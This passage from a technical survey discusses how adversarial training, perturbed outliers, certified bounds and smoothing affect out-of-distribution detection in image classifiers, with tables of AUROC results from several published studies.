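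Fifteen of the networks were trained with adversarial training or its zero-perturbation equivalent. Ten of these used an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The table gives each network's accuracy on normal images and its AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets.

| $\ell_2$ attack size in training | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
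| 0 | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| 0.01 | 75.69 | 88.50 |
| 0.03 | 75.88 | 88.37 |
| 0.05 | 75.58 | 88.86 |
| 0.1 | 74.86 | 88.53 |
| 0.25 | 74.15 | 87.90 |
| 0.5 | 73.22 | 87.50 |
| 1 | 70.50 | 85.99 |
| 3 | 62.86 | 79.85 |
| 5 | 56.15 | 74.45 |

Adversarial training did not improve detection at any perturbation size tested. Up to a size of 0.1, AUROC changes by no more than about half a point and shows no trend, so with one network per size the differences could be chance. Above 0.1, AUROC falls with each increase in size. Even the largest perturbation, with an $\ell_2$ size of 5, is faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about three brightness levels.

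The other five networks used the same kind of limit as FGSM, a maximum change to any one value, and they show the same pattern. As the limit rose from 0.5 to 8, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 54.6% and mean AUROC fell from 87.3% to 70.6%.

At an $\ell_2$ size of 1, the average AUROC in this study is only about 3 points below that of the network with no perturbation, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a 15-point rise in the error rate. The two figures measure different things, because Zhu and colleagues reported one detector at one strict threshold, while the AUROC here covers all thresholds and is averaged over 21 detectors.

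### How much of the fall is lost accuracy

Accuracy and AUROC fall together in the table, so the drop in AUROC might simply come from a worse classifier. Detectors tend to score misclassified normal images as more anomalous, which makes them harder to tell from real anomalies. A less accurate network misclassifies more normal images, so lost accuracy could lower AUROC directly.

The size of this direct effect can be estimated. Because AUROC averages over normal images, it splits exactly into a part for correctly classified images and a part for misclassified ones:

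$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues report a gap of roughly 10 points between the two parts on average. If both parts had stayed the same while accuracy fell from 75.90% to 56.15%, the overall AUROC would have dropped by about $0.1975 \times 10 \approx 2$ points. It dropped by 14.5. The softmax baseline is more sensitive, with a gap of 23 points (90.7% against 67.7%), but even there the direct effect would be only about 4.5 points.

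Their own check is consistent with this estimate. When they counted only correctly classified normal images, detection still improved with accuracy up to about the level of the standard network. Strong adversarial training thus makes anomalies harder to separate even from images the network classifies correctly.

Lost accuracy also directly raises Zhu and colleagues' error rate, since a detector has more images to reject when the classifier makes more mistakes. But four of their eight test sets contain only unknown classes, where the classifier is always wrong and its accuracy has no effect. If the other four sets accounted for the whole 15-point rise, their error rates would have had to rise by about 30 points on average. In the table above, the network at the same attack size lost only 5.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

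An indirect explanation is harder to rule out. Anything that gives a network poorer features could lower both its accuracy and its ability to detect anomalies. To test this, we can compare adversarially trained networks with other networks of the same accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for classification. Three of the 56 networks had low accuracy for other reasons. One was trained on images redrawn in the style of paintings (Stylized ImageNet), one was trained on images with noise like that used by diffusion models, and one learned most of its features without labels in a short training run (MoCo v3). The last column estimates the AUROC of an $\ell_2$-trained network with the same accuracy, using linear interpolation between the rows of the previous table.

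| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | Adversarial training at the same accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet | 60.2 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Diffusion-like noise | 67.3 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

Adversarially trained networks detect anomalies about as well as the others at 67% to 69% accuracy, but 7 points worse at 60%. Moderate adversarial training therefore seems to harm detection no more than other methods that reduce accuracy by the same amount, while strong adversarial training harms it more. This second conclusion depends on a single comparison network, and three networks are too few to establish a trend like the one Taori and colleagues fitted to 78 networks.

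Accuracy is also a poor guide to detection among the most accurate networks. The most accurate of the 56, trained with a modern recipe from the TorchVision library, scored 80.9% on normal images but had a mean AUROC of 74.3%, slightly below that of the strongest $\ell_2$ setting. One network whose spatial filters stayed random during training reached 74.9% accuracy but an AUROC of only 79.8%. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 among networks below the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, and slightly negative among those above it. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) also traces poor detection to TorchVision's newer recipes. Correcting the responsible augmentations improved detection and kept accuracy high.

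Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits. This would explain why, as accuracy fell below the standard level, confidence scores such as the softmax baseline lost much more performance than nearest-neighbour distances did. When the top logit for a normal image is only slightly larger than the others, the classifier's confidence resembles its confidence on an anomaly. An engineer who needs an adversarially trained classifier for other reasons would therefore do better to pair it with a detector based on distances or feature statistics. The Gram-matrix detector, for example, scored an average of only 1.7% below its result on the standard network across the training methods. However, Song and colleagues found large losses on photographs for the Mahalanobis detector, which is also based on distances.

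All 56 networks share one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers and again found that higher accuracy didn't bring better detection, but none of the four was adversarially trained.

### Perturbing the outliers instead

The studies discussed so far perturb normal images. Another approach, which builds on outlier exposure, perturbs outliers. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each example outlier. A network trained this way may learn to reject little beyond those examples. Moving each example in the direction that makes it look most normal to the network, while still requiring even probabilities, should extend the rejection to a region around it.

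*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) introduced a method called RATIO that perturbs both kinds of image. With $x$ a normal image, $z$ an outlier and $u$ the even split over classes, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{in}}} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{out}}} L\big(f(z+\delta), u\big).$$

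The factor $\lambda$ reflects how often outliers are expected in use relative to normal images. The paper found that the outlier term can also improve accuracy on normal images, including attacked ones. An earlier method, ACET, perturbs only the outliers, yet on CIFAR-10 it produced a classifier that got 52.3% of normal images right under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. The suggested reason is that the network learns not to let irrelevant features change its confidence, and that this carries over to normal images. Robustness on outliers is therefore connected to robustness on normal images, but these figures measure resistance to attack, not the detection of unperturbed anomalies.

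Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), provide the best evidence that perturbations can help with unperturbed anomalies. Their method uses the energy of an image, which is the energy detector's score with the sign reversed, so that anomalies should have high energy:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Before each training step, it moves the outlier towards lower energy:

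$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big).$$

This is an FGSM-style step, but it starts from an outlier instead of a normal image and makes that outlier harder to reject. The perturbed image keeps the outlier's unfamiliar content, so the objection that an FGSM image of a dog still shows a dog does not apply.

Botschen and colleagues took wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and trained them for ten more epochs. The outliers were about 10,000 images from a generator trained only on the normal data, so the method doesn't need a set of real anomalies. The table shows the average AUROC for each of two detectors on eight sets of unperturbed anomalies. As a control, one version adds random noise to the outliers instead of the gradient step.

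| Training | Softmax, CIFAR-10 | Softmax, CIFAR-100 | Energy, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 79.2 | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.4 | 81.7 | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 94.7 | 84.5 | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | 95.1 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 93.7 |

The perturbed outliers gave the best result in every column and lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with ordinary training. With the energy score on CIFAR-100, they reduced the share of missed anomalies from 42.4% with plain outlier exposure to 24.7%.

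Random noise accounts for much of the improvement over plain outlier exposure. With the energy score on CIFAR-10, noise added 2.8 points of AUROC and the gradient step added another 0.2. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, they added 6.7 and 2.6 points respectively. The noise version may have had an advantage in this comparison because two of the eight test sets were noise images.

The method's lead over other detectors also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector reached 95.6% on the ordinary network without extra training, about one point below the best figure in the table. On CIFAR-100, the strongest detector without outliers reached 90.1%, a gap of more than 3 points.

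Botschen and colleagues also perturbed the normal images to raise their energy, and trained the network to keep it low. This made performance significantly worse, in line with Song and colleagues' findings on adversarial training. *HALO* (2025) supports a different view with a two-dimensional toy problem, where training on perturbed versions of both normal points and outliers gave perfect boundaries for classification and detection. Perfect boundaries require that the perturbed regions don't overlap, which a designer can arrange in a toy problem but not among photographs. Methods that aim to withstand attacks on the detector itself often accept somewhat worse performance on ordinary anomalies. *RODEO* (2025), for example, describes a slight decrease as acceptable in exchange for robustness.

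Robustness itself also seems unlikely to produce the gain from perturbed outliers. If it did, training against stronger attacks should help more, but Botschen and colleagues found that PGD was consistently worse than the single FGSM-style step. Detection improved with step size only up to a point, then declined slightly. The perturbation seems to help mainly by producing more varied and difficult outliers, which would also explain why random noise gives part of the gain.

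## Whether detectors of natural anomalies withstand perturbed ones

A detector that flags images of house numbers as anomalies may miss the same images after someone alters them slightly to look normal to the detector. FGSM tuning does not prepare a detector for this, because the adversarial examples that stand in for anomalies during tuning all start as normal images.

| Test input | Example for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Place in FGSM tuning |
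|---|---|---|
| Perturbed normal image | A dog altered so that the classifier calls it a frog | The surrogate used for tuning |
| Natural anomaly | A house number | What the tuned detector should catch |
| Perturbed anomaly | A house number altered so that the detector accepts it | None |

An attacker can also perturb a picture of a dog so that the detector rejects it. Researchers who study attacks on detectors count that rejection as a mistake, but in FGSM tuning it counts as correct.

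### Attacks on the classifier

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors on perturbed normal images. The attacks targeted only the classifier, as FGSM does in tuning. The attack size was 8/255 (8 brightness levels) for CIFAR and 4/255 (4 levels) for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the detectors.

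| Detector | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: FGSM | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 43.6 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 85.1 | 4.1 | 70.5 |
| ODIN | 33.3 | 83.2 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 0.9 | 72.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 82.1 | 43.1 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 99.95 | 52.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 73.3 |

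The relative Mahalanobis score is an image's distance to its nearest class minus its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to normal images of all classes. The difference measures how badly the image fits that class in particular.

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the 16 against PGD in all three settings, but against FGSM it did little better than chance on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Lorenz and colleagues write that both Mahalanobis detectors partly detect FGSM images on ImageNet, but the figures support this only for the relative version. Lee and colleagues tuned on larger perturbations, and these results suggest that smaller ones might give the Mahalanobis detector too little signal to learn from.

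For the softmax baseline, an AUROC below 50% means PGD images receive more confidence than normal images. FGSM images receive less, as natural anomalies usually do. The reversal Borji found with PGD therefore doesn't seem to occur with FGSM at these attack sizes. FGSM looks like the better surrogate for tuning a confidence score, although Lorenz and colleagues advise against testing detectors with it because it is a weak attack.

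A detector that does well against a fixed attack may still fail against one designed for it. Carlini and Wagner showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) by getting past ten detection methods. An attacker who knows about the detector can take its score into account, and can start from an anomaly as easily as from a normal image.

### Anomalies perturbed to look normal

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the strongest detectors of the time. These detectors used a large vision transformer, pretrained on a broad collection of images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, to detect CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. People reach an AUROC of about 96% on this near-OOD task. The attack repeatedly moved each anomaly in the direction that made it look more normal to the detector. ODIN-style preprocessing uses the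 same direction, but the attacker takes many steps and perturbs only the anomalies.

| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC at attack size 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |

A change of one brightness level therefore made the Mahalanobis detector worse than guessing. The AUROC of a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 94.7% to below 10%. Averaging the relative Mahalanobis scores of two networks gave an AUROC of 78.6% under attack, compared with about 69% for either network alone.

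The result depends heavily on image resolution. CIFAR pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 for the transformer before perturbing them, which gave the attack 144 times as many values to change. When the attack had to change the original small picture, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only to 93.1%. Each original pixel spreads over a block of the enlarged picture, so the attacker can no longer push neighbouring values in opposite directions. The relative score reached 90.1% at the lower resolution, losing its advantage. An attacker who can submit only small images is therefore much less dangerous to this detector than one who can perturb the enlarged picture, at least at this attack size.

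Perturbations weakened detection even when the anomalies were far from the training data. With house numbers as the anomalies, they lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score from 99.4% to 34.5% at the higher resolution.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), tested existing detectors built to withstand attacks. They attacked each detector's own score using PGD with an attack size of 8/255. The table shows AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over eight anomaly datasets.

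| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| HAT | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| OSAD | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

HAT is a variant of adversarial training. ALOE trains on perturbed outliers as well as perturbed normal images, and OSAD adds layers that remove noise from the features. ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, trains a network to separate the features of normal images from those of food photographs and artificial anomalies. It perturbs the normal images and the food photographs during training.

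Azizmalayeri and colleagues' statement that almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing holds only when the attack perturbs both normal and anomalous images. Several defences stayed above 50% when it perturbed only one kind. Attacking both is a much harsher test. Suppose a normal image scores 5 for normality, an anomaly scores 2, and an attack can move any score by 2. An attack on the anomaly alone raises its score to 4, which is still below the normal image's 5. If the attack also lowers the normal image's score to 3, the anomaly ranks as more normal. An attacker who wants an anomaly accepted usually controls only the anomaly, so the column for attacked anomalies is more relevant to that threat.

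The choice of test attack can make a detector look more robust than it is, as it did with OSAD. OSAD's developers attacked only the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of test, they got an AUROC of 81.3%, which fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector instead. Song and colleagues also targeted the detector in their attacks on ODIN.

### Guaranteed bounds on confidence

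A low success rate for one attack doesn't rule out a better attack. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) instead calculate an upper bound on the confidence that any perturbation of a given size can produce. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each input and activation with a range. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.2, and each can change by 0.1. The largest possible result is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and the smallest is $2 \times 0.3 - 0.3 = 0.3$. The next layer takes the range from 0.3 to 0.9 as input, and the process repeats up to the logits.

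At the end, let $\bar d_{kl}$ be the upper limit on how far logit $k$ can exceed logit $l$, with $\bar d_{kk} = 0$. The classifier's confidence then satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{confidence}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\bar d_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed about 23%. During training, GOOD lowers the limits on these logit differences for a large set of outlier images while teaching the network to classify normal images as usual. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was guaranteed not to exceed 22.7% under any perturbation up to 0.01, about 2.6 brightness levels.

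The table gives AUROC in percent. The anomalies are CIFAR-100 images, and only they are perturbed. The guaranteed figure is what the AUROC would be if every anomaly reached its calculated limit.

| Training | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD, limits on 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
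| GOOD, limits on all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The guarantee lowers GOOD's score on clean anomalies by about 7 points relative to outlier exposure if GOOD applies the limits to the easiest 80% of training outliers, and by 22 points if it applies them to all. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the larger drop to outlier images that show CIFAR-10 classes. The network can keep its confidence low around those images only by also lowering it for normal images. Classification accuracy was 90.1% for both ordinary training and the 80% version. When the normal data were house numbers, which are easier to separate from photographs, GOOD gave nearly perfect guarantees.

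ACET, which trains on perturbed outliers, did better than GOOD under attack. Its guaranteed AUROC is zero, but its true worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%, because interval bounds can be very loose for a network not trained to keep them tight. The worst case for the 80% version of GOOD is known to within about 6 points. Which is preferable depends on whether the user needs a guarantee, though GOOD's 42.3% is itself worse than guessing.

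### Training for stable embeddings

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, try to make the network's features return to where they were after a small perturbation. Their detector, AROS, works on an embedding, the list of features a network computes for an image. They build it in three stages:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on normal images, then remove its last layer to get embeddings.
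2. Fit a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and draw artificial anomalies from its low-probability regions.
3. Train a further layer and a two-way output to separate normal embeddings from the artificial ones.

The further layer treats an embedding as the starting point $z(0)$ of a system that changes over time according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z).$$

A point $z^*$ where $h(z^*)=0$ is an equilibrium, because a system that starts there stays there. It is asymptotically stable if a system that starts nearby stays nearby and eventually returns to it. In one dimension, $h(z) = -2(z - z^*)$ has a stable equilibrium at $z^*$, because a displacement shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2t}$, leaving about 14% of it at $t=1$. If the coefficient were $+2$, the displacement would grow more than sevenfold in the same time. AROS adds terms to the training loss that encourage stable equilibria near both normal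 embeddings and artificial anomalies, and the output layer keeps the two groups apart.

With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% when PGD perturbed both kinds of image at 8/255. The best earlier method reached 37.8% under the same attack. Two stronger attacks lowered AROS to 78.9% and 76.4%. The stability terms account for most of the gain. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced them with an ordinary classification loss, the AUROC under PGD fell to 17.6%.

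On clean anomalies, AROS scored below a Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary network, by a margin that varied with the dataset. For this pair of datasets, it almost matched the Mahalanobis detector's 88.5%. On house numbers, it reached 93.0%, against 99.1%. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 82.0% without an attack and 74.0% with one, while the best detector of clean anomalies averaged 93.4% without an attack and 1.6% with one.

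These results cover particular attacks and carry no guarantee like GOOD's. The stability theory describes what happens to an embedding displaced slightly from an equilibrium, and a perturbed image might start too far away for it to apply. ATD's results also call for caution. With both kinds of image attacked, its AUROC was 69.3% in the original tests but 37.1% when Mirzaei and Mathis used only CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. They attribute the difference to the original average including easy datasets, such as handwritten digits.

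### Smoothing an existing detector

GOOD and AROS both require new training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, published in May 2026, offer a post-hoc alternative called ROSS. It makes 25 copies of an input with different random noise, scores each copy with an existing detector, and takes the median score $m$. It also computes $s$, the median distance of the scores from $m$. The final score for normality is

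$$S = \min(\tau, m) + \max(0, m - \tau)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that 95% of normal images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If $\tau$ is 0.6 and an input has a median of 0.8, its final score is 1.3 when $s$ is 0.02 and 0.9 when $s$ is 0.1. An input with a median below 0.6 gets no bonus for stability.

On CIFAR-10, with anomalies perturbed by up to 8/255, ROSS raised the softmax baseline's AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7%. It raised the AUROC of fDBD, a detector that estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes, from 17.9% to 58.8%. Both results are only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline reached 37.5% with ROSS and fDBD reached 44.7%, both worse than guessing.

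More noise gives more protection up to a point but makes clean anomalies harder to detect. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 for GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, anomalies attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

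Stoica and colleagues recommend a noise level of 0.1, which scores 6.4 points lower on clean anomalies than the smallest noise level. Computing time rises modestly, from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics processor can score the copies together.

ROSS assumes that scores fluctuate more for anomalies than for normal images. With GEN, this was true on CIFAR-10, where the fluctuation alone had an AUROC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the AUROC was 34.4% and 38.4%, so anomalies tended to have steadier scores than normal images. ROSS did almost exactly as well as the plain median on those two datasets, which suggests that the stability bonus contributes little outside CIFAR-10.

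The main tests also attacked the underlying detector's score rather than the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues tried an attack designed for ROSS and found it about 3 points less effective than the standard attack. That is reassuring, but they report this result only for CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and an attack size of 4/255.

### Whether such anomalies occur in practice

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, object that perturbations of this kind are unlikely to occur naturally and are often unrelated to what an image shows. A camera will almost never produce the exact pattern of tiny changes that defeats a particular detector, but it may well capture a house number in an unusual colour or at an odd angle. A fixed test set can easily lack such pictures.

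They therefore search for plausible anomalies that a detector misses. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One version rotates, shifts and stretches a real anomaly, another changes its colours, and a third is StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the anomaly dataset. If $f$ is the detector's anomaly score, the search draws samples from

$$p(z) \propto e^{-f(g(z))/T},$$

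which favours images that the detector accepts. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly. Sampling lets the search leave a region where it has found only a mild failure and look for a worse one elsewhere.

The table shows AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 detectors, with images of house numbers as the anomalies. ATOM trains on difficult, perturbed outliers, and CSI uses features learned by comparing altered versions of images.

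| Detector | Unaltered | Small perturbations | Shape changes | Colour changes | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

ATOM withstood small perturbations almost perfectly but missed many of the generated house numbers, while CSI did the reverse. Resistance to small perturbations is therefore a poor guide to how a detector handles other variations. The Mahalanobis detector did badly on both, even though Yoon and colleagues had tuned it on held-out house numbers. It tended to accept images with a pink or cyan tint.

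These figures don't measure how often a detector would fail in ordinary use either. Each generated image is the most successful of up to 2,000 attempts to fool that detector. Yoon and colleagues' method finds failures that could plausibly happen, but they acknowledge that it is itself a kind of adversarial attack.

Such inputs may be rare in nature, but an attacker can make them on purpose. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give the example of a financial service that must spot anomalous patterns even when an adversary has altered them. Someone hiding fraud can search for an altered input that escapes detection, and needs only one. The attacker may not need access to the network's internals. The small perturbations in the last table came from a search that used only the detector's scores, and they lowered the Mahalanobis detector's performance from 99.3% to 58.1%. Keeping the scores secret would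 make that search harder.

Where nobody has a motive to attack, Yoon and colleagues' objection is much stronger, and worse detection of clean anomalies is harder to justify. Even then, the detector may gain some robustness to ordinary corruption in return. Mirzaei and Mathis tested detectors on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, using CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. AROS averaged 81.8%, and the next best detector averaged 74.9%.
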